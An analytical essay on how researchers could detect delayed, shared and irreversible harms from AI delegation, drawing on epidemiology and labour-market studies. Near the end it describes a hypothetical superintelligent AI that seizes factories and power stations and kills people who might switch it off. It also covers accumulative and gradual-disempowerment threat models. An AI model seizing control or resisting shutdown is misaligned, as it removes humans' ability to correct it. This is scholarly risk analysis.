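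The results of delegating work to AI may look good before the harm appears. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a worker who delegates more when AI improves performance, and whose skill grows with practice and decays with delegation. Under some conditions, performance rises at first and later falls below what the worker would have achieved without AI. This is a mathematical result, so it shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how common it is or when it would happen.

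A study could detect delayed harm if it followed people for long enough and tested their abilities. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) questioned participants in three waves, during which normal use of AI for regular work rose from 19.0 to 65.2 percent. The paper interprets patterns in their confidence as skill erosion. But people may lose confidence without losing ability, because they have learned how hard a problem is or because the AI is better at it than they are.

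### Trainees who never become experts

The delay is probably much longer when AI replaces the work that beginners learn from. Suppose the benefits office has 40 senior officers, two of whom retire each year, and training a replacement takes eight years. If the office stops hiring trainees today, the people already in training will fill every vacancy for eight years, and the number of senior officers will stay at 40. The number will then fall by two a year. If the office resumes hiring when the decline begins, the new trainees will need eight years to qualify, and by then only 24 senior officers will be left.

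*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a subtler version of this problem. Novices learn tacit knowledge, which can't be fully written down, by working beside experts, and later become experts themselves. Automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately. But the best experts then need fewer novices, so some novices learn from less skilled experts and later pass on what they learned. This can slow growth even if the total number of entry-level jobs stays the same.

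The model also allows for the opposite result. If automation lets the best experts run much larger operations, more novices may work with them, which would spread knowledge faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, because junior employment has been weaker in occupations more exposed to AI. But that evidence doesn't show where the affected people went next or what they learned there, and the evidence that graduates are taking jobs at less prestigious firms is only anecdotal. The employment data support the first step of the argument, but the later shortage of expertise is still a prediction.

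Such a shortage could also go unnoticed for a long time. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that a firm could be full of people who are good at using AI's output but can't tell when it is wrong, and that nobody would find out until a truly novel problem came up. If so, the delay in noticing would add to the years of missed training.

### The policy myopia model

An institution may lose its ability to take work back through fading skills, retirements and a lack of trainees all at once. Sahoo tries to put numbers on this in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. The paper imagines governments after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. "Policy myopia" is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower risks. Sahoo argues that it encourages governments to hand decisions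 to AI, which in turn weakens their capacity to question what the AI recommends. The model's main equation is

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − α)

where C is that human capacity, D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and α applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ, the erosion from delegation, at 8 percent a year and α, the atrophy from disuse, at 9 percent. With full delegation and no use, capacity would therefore shrink by 17 percent a year and halve in under four years. Sahoo's simulations reach a point of irreversible loss after 15 to 20 years.

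The evidence for the two rates is weak. For erosion, Sahoo cites a finding that people's accuracy in correcting AI fell by 10 to 15 percent a month, and says this suggests a loss of 10 to 15 percent a year. A monthly loss of 10 percent would compound to about 72 percent a year if it continued. Sahoo makes a similar inference for atrophy, but says a few lines later that losses of 10 to 20 percent a month equal 60 to 95 percent a year.

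Several of the cited works also seem unlikely to contain the figures Sahoo attributes to them. The source for a monthly decline in complex cognitive skills is a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, and the source for institutional losses when leaders change is an article on superintelligence and corporate capitalism. Sahoo cites a 1989 book for an 8 percent yearly loss after the privatisation of UK prisons, but Britain's first modern privately run prison opened in 1992.

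As historical support, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. The percentages can't be right, because the federal government spent more than $2.5 trillion in 2007. They may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the dollar figures are correct, they don't show that an agency has lost the ability to do the work, because a smaller budget could reflect a political choice.

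Sahoo tests the model with three pairs of rates:

| Scenario | Erosion (δ) | Atrophy (α) | Years until irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3% | 2% | 40–50 |
| Baseline | 8% | 9% | 15–20 |
| Aggressive | 15% | 15% | 8–12 |

The date ranges from 8 to 50 years, so the model is of little use as a forecast. Sahoo puts more weight on the collapse of capacity in all three scenarios. But the equation has no term for recovery, so capacity can only fall or stay level, whatever the rates. A real test of that result would change the equation. If, for illustration, training restored a tenth of the missing capacity each year, then with the baseline rates and full delegation, capacity would settle at about 37 percent of its original level instead of approaching zero. The loss would still be serious, but an institution could stop it from getting worse and could reduce it with more training.

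The idea behind the model is still reasonable, but it is not yet known how quickly an agency loses the ability to take work back, and the figures of 8 and 9 percent don't show it.

### Why the lags are hard to estimate

If a shortage of trainees takes eight years to become a shortage of experts, no method can find that effect in the few years of data since ChatGPT's release. The Italian researchers had 45 years of data on deaths but still had to guess at consumption before 1946.

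The rapid growth of AI makes short records even less informative. In the invented example above, exposure doubled every year, reaching 8 last year and 16 this year. Consider a rival model in which the whole effect arrives after one year, with a weight of 0.3375. Like the original model, it gives an effect of 2.7 now (8 × 0.3375) and 5.4 next year. The two models would make the same predictions for as long as use kept doubling. If use froze at 16, the effect would stop at 5.4 under the rival model but rise to 16 under the original. The data so far could not show which model was right, even though the original implies about three times as much eventual harm.

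Gasparrini and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in daily pollution data, where exposures on neighbouring days are so similar that estimates for individual lags are often very imprecise. Fitting a smooth curve across the lags makes the estimates more precise, but only by assuming something about the shape of the effect. Data with irregular exposure would help more, such as records from an office that stopped using AI for a year.

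AI itself also changes. Many statistical models of trends assume stationarity, meaning that properties of a series such as its average and variability stay stable over time. Moreno-Montoya and Rodríguez-Villamizar (2026), in *Time series analysis in health research*, warn about structural breaks, where an outside event such as a pandemic suddenly shifts a trend. A major new AI model could have this effect. The Italian asbestos model could treat a ton of asbestos from 1960 like a ton from 1980, but an hour with a chatbot that drafts letters is a different exposure from an hour with an agent that settles claims. Weights estimated from the first might be badly wrong for the second. Researchers could analyse each generation of AI separately, but each record would then be even shorter.

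Changes in how people record the outcome can cause similar trouble. Italian death records had no separate code for mesothelioma until 2003, so researchers had to estimate what share of earlier pleural cancers were mesotheliomas. Sartore and colleagues note that without this correction, the forecast would have put the peak later. A skills test that the office rewrote every year would cause the same kind of problem.

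### Early signs

Researchers don't always have to wait for the final outcome. In Italy, the mesothelioma death rate peaked in the early 1990s among people aged 45 to 49 and in the early 2010s among those aged 65 to 69, and it is expected to peak in the late 2020s among those over 85. Later generations had less exposure to asbestos, so the rate fell first among younger people. The decline in the youngest of these groups began about 30 years before the expected peak in total deaths. It was a weak sign because the disease is rare at that age, and in 2020 it killed only five men under 50.

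For AI, the equivalent is an intermediate sign, something that changes after the exposure but before the outcome. In the example of the 40 senior officers, the number of trainees falls in the first year and the number of experts only in the ninth. Anyone who counted trainees would have eight years' warning. The benefits office could watch for several such signs, none of which would be conclusive:

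| Possible later loss | Early sign | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Officers can't assess claims without AI | Lower scores on short tests without it | They may only be rusty and recover within days |
| Too few experts | Fewer trainees, or less time spent with senior officers | The office may be able to hire experts from elsewhere |
| The office can't take the work back | Departures of staff who have run the process by hand | Good records may let new staff learn it quickly |

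Sahoo suggests some signs of this sort, including how long policy experts stay in their jobs and how often people challenge AI recommendations. Length of service is easy to measure and worth recording, although experts also leave for better pay. The number of challenges is as ambiguous as the benefits office's overturn rate.

An early sign is useful only if it predicts the later loss. The Italian researchers could be fairly confident in their early sign because the younger and older patients had the same disease from the same cause. Nobody has yet shown that offices with fewer trainees or worse scores on unaided tests later lose control of their decisions. To find out, someone would have to record these signs in many offices now and compare them years later with what the staff could still do.

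## Baselines and comparison groups when everyone is exposed

Comparing offices some years from now would work only if some had used AI much less than others. If every office buys the same software and every officer relies on it equally, officers' scores on a skills test will still differ, but the differences won't be due to the software. A researcher might find that the weaker officers had less training and conclude that training was the whole problem, even if the software had lowered everyone's score.

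### A cause that everyone shares

*Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) describes the medical version of this problem. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people would find no difference in smoking, only differences in susceptibility, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Rose therefore distinguished the causes of cases (why one person falls ill and a neighbour does not) from the causes of incidence (why a population has so many cases).

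Rose gave drinking water as a real example. Everyone in Scotland had soft water, and studies there showed no visible relation between the water and deaths from heart disease. Across the UK, where water hardness varies, towns with softer water had more of these deaths. Rose called this only a possible effect, but even if it was real, a study confined to Scotland could not have detected it.

Even where exposure varies, a major cause of a disease can explain little about who gets it. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* reports that in a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7 percent of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths, yet 95 percent of those deaths were among smokers. Most smokers die of something else, so smoking poorly predicts who will get lung cancer. Reliance on AI might likewise poorly predict which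 officers lose their judgment, even if it is the reason so many do.

When everyone in a population is exposed, researchers can compare whole populations, such as villages with and without clean water. This risks the ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. Even if officials are less skilled on average in countries that use more AI, the officials who use AI may not be the ones who lack skill.

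Groups unexposed to AI are getting harder to find. Genre and Parpais report that in an early 2026 survey of about 7,000 French firms, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI. Most used it mainly in support functions, so researchers can still compare light users with heavy ones. But even firms that have bought no AI have some exposure, because their staff may use a chatbot at home and their customers may send AI-written complaints.

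### Lead in petrol

Leaded petrol is probably the best example of researchers measuring a harm that nearly everyone shared. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and exhaust spread it almost everywhere. In the late 1970s, about 88 percent of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level of concern US health authorities later adopted. The geochemist Clair Patterson had argued in 1965 that doctors were mistaking typical lead levels for natural ones. He estimated that the average American had about a hundred times the natural amount.

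Herbert Needleman and colleagues had no unexposed children to study, so they compared children with more lead to children with less. Their 1979 paper, *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels*, used milk teeth shed by first- and second-graders in two towns near Boston. A tooth stores lead for years, so it gives something close to a measure of cumulative exposure, while a blood test mostly reflects the past few weeks. The 58 children tested with high lead levels had an average IQ of 102.1, compared with 106.6 for the 100 with low levels, and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the parents' IQ. Teachers also rated the classroom behaviour of 2,146 children, and the ratings were worse for children with more lead.

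A typical high-lead child scored slightly above the test's nominal average of 100, so a doctor who examined that child alone would have found nothing wrong. Critics objected to how Needleman selected the children, and some alleged misconduct. Official investigations found errors but no misconduct.

Later studies followed children from infancy, which made the case depend much less on Needleman's. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) pooled seven of them, with 1,333 children in four countries. IQ fell by about four points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, by about two more between 10 and 20, and by about one more between 20 and 30.

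If that curve is right, comparing American children in the 1970s with each other would have missed most of the damage. A child with a lead level of 30 would have scored about three points below a child with a level of 10, but both would already have lost the first four points. The steep early part of the curve is also the most disputed, because low-lead families tend to be better off and imperfect adjustment for this could exaggerate the loss.

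Removing lead from petrol let researchers compare exposure over time. Between 1976 and 1980, as American refineries used less lead, average blood lead levels fell by about 37 percent. In Sweden, Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling (2020) followed about 800,000 children from neighbourhoods where the phase-out had reduced exposure by different amounts, and found that even low exposure affected how they did later in life.

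*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated how many IQ points Americans alive in 2015 had lost to lead. The study combined national blood surveys with population figures, and used records of petrol consumption to estimate exposure in the years before the surveys. Applying a published relationship between lead and IQ gave a total loss of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person and about 5.9 for people born in the late 1960s.

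The total of 824 million lost IQ points is less exact than it sounds. Nobody measured blood lead in most children born before the 1970s, and any confounding in the relationship between lead and IQ carries over into the total. Blood tests also cannot show how much of the lead came from petrol rather than paint, water pipes or the solder in food cans, though news reports often blamed petrol for the whole loss.

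The estimate of lead's effect compares Americans with how they would have been without lead exposure, rather than with their parents. Raw scores on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, probably because of factors such as better schooling and nutrition. Someone who compared the children of 1970 with those of 1940 would have seen a gain and might have concluded that lead was harmless. Similarly, AI could make people less capable than they would otherwise have been even while their measured abilities rise.

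### A small shift in the average

A loss of a few IQ points is small for any one person, but across a population it can nearly double the share of people with very low scores. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so the 4.5-point gap in Needleman's study is 0.3 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution and everyone's falls by that amount, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the original average rises from 2.3 to 4.5 percent, because that mark is now only 1.7 standard deviations below the new average. The share more than two standard deviations above the original average falls from 2.3 to 1.1 percent.

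In a hypothetical example, claims officers might average 80 on a skills test, with a standard deviation of 10, and need 60 to assess claims safely. If AI lowered the average to 77, the share scoring below 60 would rise from 2.3 to 4.5 percent. In an office of 40, that is about one more officer, which a manager would attribute to chance, but among 100,000 officers it is about 2,200 more.

This calculation assumes that everyone loses the same amount. If only a tenth of officers were affected, the average could still fall by 3 points, but those affected would have lost 30 points on average. A monitor should therefore record the distribution of scores as well as the average.

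A study with about 175 exposed and 175 unexposed people would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Even a million people would not be enough if the study had no earlier scores or people with less exposure to compare them with.

### Shifting baselines

Earlier scores are useful only if people remember to look at them. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this problem in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). Each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures decline from there. By the time the next generation starts work, stocks have fallen further, and the lower level becomes the new normal. Each generation may therefore measure its own losses accurately while no one records the total.

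Creeping normality, discussed earlier, happens to people who live through the whole change. Shifting baselines can occur even if everyone's memory is perfect, because the people who saw the earlier state retire or die. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed three generations of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many fishing grounds that had once been productive.

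At the benefits office, an officer who joined in the sixth year would never have seen a colleague refuse to apply a rule that didn't fit the case. She might correctly say that the office hadn't changed during her career. Records from before she joined can help show what she missed. McClenachan (2009) measured fish in photographs of anglers with their catch at Key West, Florida, and estimated that the average weight of a trophy fish fell from about 20 kilograms in the late 1950s to 2.3 kilograms in 2007. The equivalent for the office would be case files from before the software, which show how often officers made exceptions and the reasons they gave.

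An old baseline is not necessarily a good one. Some of the exceptions officers made may have been favours for friends. The files would show how much discretion officers once had, but people would still have to decide how much of it they wanted back.

### If culture changes what people want

Records help people who want to know what they have lost, but in *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo argues that cultural change might remove that wish, because it also alters the preferences by which people would judge the change. Sahoo concludes that public consultations, consumer boycotts and elections can't protect culture, since all of them depend on people noticing a problem and objecting. Regulators would instead have to authorise new kinds of cultural AI before companies released them.

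Opinion surveys do have this weakness, but the argument applies equally to changes that most people welcome. Culture also changed what people thought about slavery and votes for women, and few would want the judgments of 1800 to settle those questions today. A change in preferences is therefore not by itself evidence of a loss. Such a change may still be recognisable, because there are at least three ways to look for it.

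Archives that predate the exposure can show that a change took place. Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words, such as "delves", that were much more common in 2024 than earlier years predicted. Using an approach borrowed from studies of excess deaths during the pandemic, they estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts. The archive does not show whether the scientists wrote what they meant.

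Researchers can repeat old survey questions, with the same wording, to see whether opinions have changed. But people may also change the standard they use to answer. King and colleagues (2004) addressed this by asking respondents to rate fictional people on the same scale as themselves. In one survey, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party. Chinese respondents also rated the fictional people higher, and correcting for this reversed the ranking.

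Researchers could describe, say, a woman whose AI assistant chooses her news, her holidays and whom she replies to, and ask people every few years how much she is in charge of her life. If the ratings gradually rose, people's standard would have changed, which is the change Sahoo expects to go unnoticed. The ratings could not show which standard was better.

Groups less exposed to AI can judge its effects from outside, but they usually differ in other ways too. A religious community that avoids AI, for example, probably disliked it from the start. Changing people's exposure and then asking them again is more informative. Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards they reported higher well-being and chose to use Facebook much less, which suggests that some of their earlier use was not what they wanted once they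 had tried going without it. A similar experiment with AI assistants could test an individual's preferences, but it could not let anyone experience a month in a society without AI.

Sahoo's argument still holds in part, because a slow change could reach nearly everyone, including the people who write the survey questions. Sahoo proposes citizens' assemblies that would meet in 18-month cycles and adjust the baseline of the cultural index. These could make the problem worse if the members of each assembly started from the culture they grew up in. Publishing every new score alongside the score on the original baseline would prevent this.

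### Finding a usable comparison

In a natural experiment, exposure changes for reasons that have little to do with the outcome, so researchers can use it almost like a trial. An outage is the simplest kind for AI. It works as an unplanned withdrawal test, but it can't show what people would have been like if they had never used the tool.

If one office gets AI two years before another, the later office can serve as a comparison group for those two years. Researchers subtract the change in its scores from the change in the earlier office's scores. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both offices equally, such as a new law. It assumes that the two offices' scores would have moved in parallel without AI, which is doubtful if the best-run office volunteered to go first. A ministry could avoid that problem by drawing lots to decide which offices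 get AI first.

Cumulative harm creates a further trap. Suppose, for illustration, that AI lowers the average score by two points in each year of use:

| Average score | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A, AI from year 1 | 80 | 78 | 76 | 74 |
| Office B, AI from year 3 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 78 |

In the first two years, A loses four points and B loses none, so comparing them gives the correct result. In the third year both lose two, so a researcher who used A as the comparison group for B's adoption would conclude that AI had no effect. Only offices that haven't yet adopted AI are suitable for comparison, and none are left once the last one adopts it.

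Bans can create a comparison group after people have adopted AI, but some people evade them. When Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the spring of 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of software that bypasses censorship rose at the same time.

The remaining option is to use places with little AI use as the comparison group. Banque de France's *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?* (2026) compares 625 French firms with firms in eleven other euro-area countries and finds significantly lower AI adoption in France. Firm size and industry do not explain the gap, which makes the comparison more promising. But French firms more often cited concerns about data, privacy and ethics as barriers. If those concerns also lead firms to keep people in charge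 of decisions, French workers could retain more influence for reasons unrelated to how little AI they use.

### The school bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026), New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

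New York offers the better comparison because its high schools are outside the ban. Researchers could compare how younger and older students' results changed, and check whether the same difference appeared elsewhere in the state. The state gives standardised English and maths tests up to eighth grade and different exams after that, so researchers would need a common test. Los Angeles has no exempt group, so researchers could only compare it with other districts.

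Neither ban removes AI from students' lives. Suppose students do three-quarters of their AI use at home and the ban ends all of the rest. If giving up AI completely would raise scores by four points, the ban would raise them by about one, assuming the effect is proportional to use. A result near zero would therefore be weak evidence that AI does no harm. Students might also use AI more at home to make up for losing it at school.

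The large number of students helps less than it seems to, because a district-wide change, such as a new reading curriculum, affects hundreds of thousands of children together. For many purposes, this is a study of two districts. Both had also restricted mobile phones in 2025, and a delayed effect of those restrictions could be mistaken for an effect of the AI ban. The bans may not last long enough to reveal slow effects.

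Students expected to use less AI from September 2026 are still worth studying. Researchers should use results from before that date as the baseline and record how much AI students actually use, at school and at home. Exam scores alone would be a poor measure of agency. It would be better to have students write an argument by hand, then give them a flawed AI-written reply and see whether they notice the flaw. For students who have already used chatbots for years, the results would show the effects of cutting back, which may differ from the effects of never having started.

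### When the people who were harmed leave

The healthy-worker survivor effect is a bias in studies of occupational disease. In a dusty workplace, for example, workers who get ill from the dust tend to quit or move to cleaner jobs, while those who tolerate it stay and accumulate more exposure. The workers with the most exposure can then look healthier than the rest, which can make the dust look harmless or even beneficial.

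An invented example shows how this could happen with AI. A hundred officers average 80 on a skills test. After two years with AI, half still score 80 and half have fallen to 60, so the average for all hundred is 70. But 40 of the officers whose scores fell have found the job dull and left. The 60 who remain average 76.7, so a researcher who tests only them finds a loss of 3.3 points instead of 10.

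The bias can also run in the other direction. People who feel an assistant weakening their judgment may stop using it, but those who have become dependent may be the least able to stop. If most people who quit were fine, the remaining users would look worse than a typical person who had tried it.

Following everyone who started, including people who leave, solves much of the problem. Adjusting for who is still employed isn't enough, because employment is partly a result of earlier exposure and also determines later exposure. In 1986 the epidemiologist James Robins introduced the g-formula for this situation. Researchers estimate how exposure affects health and the chance of leaving in each period, then use those estimates to calculate what would have happened to the whole original group under a fixed level of exposure. The method needs good data on why people leave, which personnel files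 often lack.

A related problem in studies of pay is that average pay can rise even if nobody gets a raise. If firms hire fewer young people, the workers who remain have on average been there longer and earn more. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US payroll records to study workers in jobs exposed to AI. Because of this problem, it also looked separately at people who stayed with one firm and at new recruits. Differences in base pay were small in both groups, while the difference in employment was large.

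### Young people's jobs in three countries

That difference in employment is now the most debated evidence on AI and work. A fall in junior hiring may be an early sign of a later shortage of experts, but the difference does not measure human influence.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout the study period. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the 40 percent of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people for the exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them.

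The measured decline in young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations depends on the baseline. These occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points from that peak, which leaves it about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level.

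The estimate also depends on which differences between occupations the researchers adjust for. The fall in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, was about 18 percent without adjustment and about 9 percent after adjusting for the share of workers with a degree. Either figure could be the better estimate. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. But the unadjusted figure wrongly attributes some of the pandemic's effect to AI if the pandemic damaged graduates' education.

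Remote work is another possible explanation. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports on research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentives to hire young people. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because AI can often help with jobs that people can do from home. In the ADP data, adjusting for remote work reduced the fall only from 18 to 15 percent. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much more.

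France shows a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

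These results are compatible with each other. If fewer people leave, firms have fewer vacancies to fill, and young people looking for a first job suffer most. That could happen without AI. Many firms may also be holding back on junior posts because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they use it yet. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would miss such an effect, for the reason Rose gave.

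Canadian researchers are more sceptical. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Some of the trends began before AI was widely available, and the study could not separate recent ones from the effects of the pandemic, population change and trade disputes with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found, in the words of a MoneySense headline, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. According to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, Canadian businesses have hired less since chatbots became popular, regardless of exposure. But the Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are finding it increasingly hard to get a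 job.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things and using different data. Total employment can grow while hiring falls if people stay in their jobs longer. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only about 2 points in a large national survey, where the margin of error included zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19 percent figure probably overstates the national gap.

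### Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill suggested nine things to consider before treating an association as causal: its strength, consistency, specificity, timing, gradient, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, support from experiments, and analogy with known causes. People often use them as a checklist, but Hill warned that none of them could prove or disprove causation. He meant them to help answer the more basic question of whether any other explanation fits the facts as well or better.

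For young people's jobs, specificity is the most useful of the nine criteria. In the US data, employment of young workers fell in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and did not fall in the same way where they use it mainly for assistance. Rising interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, and adjusting for them barely changed the result. Remote work might explain why young workers were affected most, but it is less clear why its effect would differ between these two groups of occupations.

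The timing fits the AI explanation less well. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year, so a decline already visible in 2022 probably had another cause, at least at first. But the US gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked and the pandemic boom had ended.

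Agreement between the results from the United States, Britain and France is weaker evidence of AI's role than it would normally be, because all three countries went through a pandemic, a shift to remote work and a rise in interest rates at about the same time. These shared events could have biased the studies in the same direction. Canada went through them too, so its weaker results are a reason to doubt AI's role, though they don't disprove it.

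Compared with the fifth of US occupations least exposed to AI, young people's employment was 4 percent higher in the second fifth, 1 percent lower in the third, 15 percent lower in the fourth and 18 percent lower in the most exposed. This looks more like a sudden drop between the third and fourth fifths than a steady decline as exposure rises. AI could cause such a drop if it affected hiring only once it could do most of a job, but so could some other difference between office and manual work.

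The plausibility of an explanation adds little, since economists can tell a believable story about AI, remote work or interest rates. On balance, AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some American occupations, but nobody has yet established by how much. The evidence is suggestive for France and weak for Canada. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) says that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

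Experimental evidence would help most. A large employer could introduce an AI tool at randomly chosen branches first and compare how many juniors each branch hires over the next two years.

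## Thresholds and irreversible loss

A randomised trial could show how much an AI tool reduces junior hiring, but not how much of a reduction is too much. People often answer that kind of question by looking for a threshold, but the word can mean four things that can be far apart: the level at which harm begins, the level at which researchers can detect it, the level a regulator tolerates, or the point past which recovery fails.

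### Arsenic in drinking water

Arsenic gets into groundwater from rock, and drinking it for decades can cause cancers of the skin, lung and bladder. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Taiwanese villages where wells contained several hundred micrograms per litre. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency lowered the legal limit from 50 micrograms per litre to 10. It thought waterworks could reach 3, but decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. The limit is therefore the level the agency tolerates, and its non-binding health goal is zero.

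The goal of zero reflects the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to the dose, however small the dose is:

Extra risk = slope × dose

A US National Research Council committee estimated in 2001 that a lifetime of drinking water with arsenic at the legal limit would cause roughly three extra cases of lung or bladder cancer per 1,000 people. If risk is proportional to dose, water with a tenth as much arsenic would still cause about 300 extra cases in a population of a million. Some toxicologists think this assumption is wrong for arsenic, because cells may be able to cope with very low doses.

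It is hard to settle this by studying people. Suppose 8 percent of a population would get one of these cancers anyway. To have a good chance of detecting a rise to 8.3 percent, researchers would need to follow about 130,000 people in each group for life. A smaller study would probably find nothing at the legal limit, whether or not the water was causing cancer.

Regulators can use a benchmark dose to set standards without knowing where harm begins. Researchers choose a small increase in harm, fit a curve to the data and find the dose that produces it. Regulators usually work from the lower end of the confidence interval for that dose. In 2010 an expert committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency chose a 0.5 percent increase in lung cancer and got a lower limit of 3 micrograms of arsenic per kilogram of body weight per day. In 2024 the European Food Safety Authority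 got a lower limit of 0.06 micrograms, using a study of skin cancer and a different size of increase. Neither figure is a safe dose, since a benchmark dose causes some harm by definition.

Nobody has calculated a benchmark dose for AI, but the method would suit the benefits office. The benchmark could be the share of claims that officers can delegate before their failure rate on an unaided test rises by five percentage points. The limit would be the lower end of the benchmark's confidence interval, so a small study, which gives a wider interval, would set a stricter limit. Looking for the highest share with no measurable decline can instead make the limit too lenient, because a small study can miss a real decline. For example, if a small trial and a large one both put the benchmark at 40 percent of claims, the limit might be 15 percent in the small trial and 33 percent in the large one.

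If skills decline in proportion to the share of claims delegated, any delegation causes some loss, and the office has to decide how much it will accept.

### Collapse after a trigger

None of these levels indicates whether anyone can undo the harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) centers on that question and contrasts two ways AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

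A decisive AI catastrophe is sudden. In the standard thought experiment, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips takes control of factories and power stations, and gets rid of people because they might switch it off. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have polluted public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash during the blackouts, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though a society without the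 earlier damage might have survived the same attack.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread, but much weaker evidence that they can be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Kasirzadeh also does not specify where the critical thresholds lie.

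### Drift without a trigger

The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no blackout or war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the two possibilities in a formula. If C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and E is a permanent loss, such as extinction or the end of meaningful human influence, then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)

The last term covers drift. Someone who estimates the risk by listing possible catastrophes has in effect set that term to zero.

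Collapse and drift also have different warning signs. A government worried about collapse should watch how well society absorbs small shocks: how long a city takes to restore power, whether hospitals have spare capacity, and how many banks depend on the same software. To detect drift, it should watch whether people can still change what institutions do.

These signs can conflict. Suppose the benefits office has two backup systems and recovers from any software failure in ten minutes, which makes it very resilient in Kasirzadeh's sense. But if no minister can change how the software weighs medical evidence, the backups only make that lack of control more durable. A researcher who measured only resilience would count the backups as an improvement.

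### What the gradual accounts leave out

In August 2026 Jedlička criticised both accounts for moving too directly from the spread of AI to its consequences, mainly by leaving out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it.

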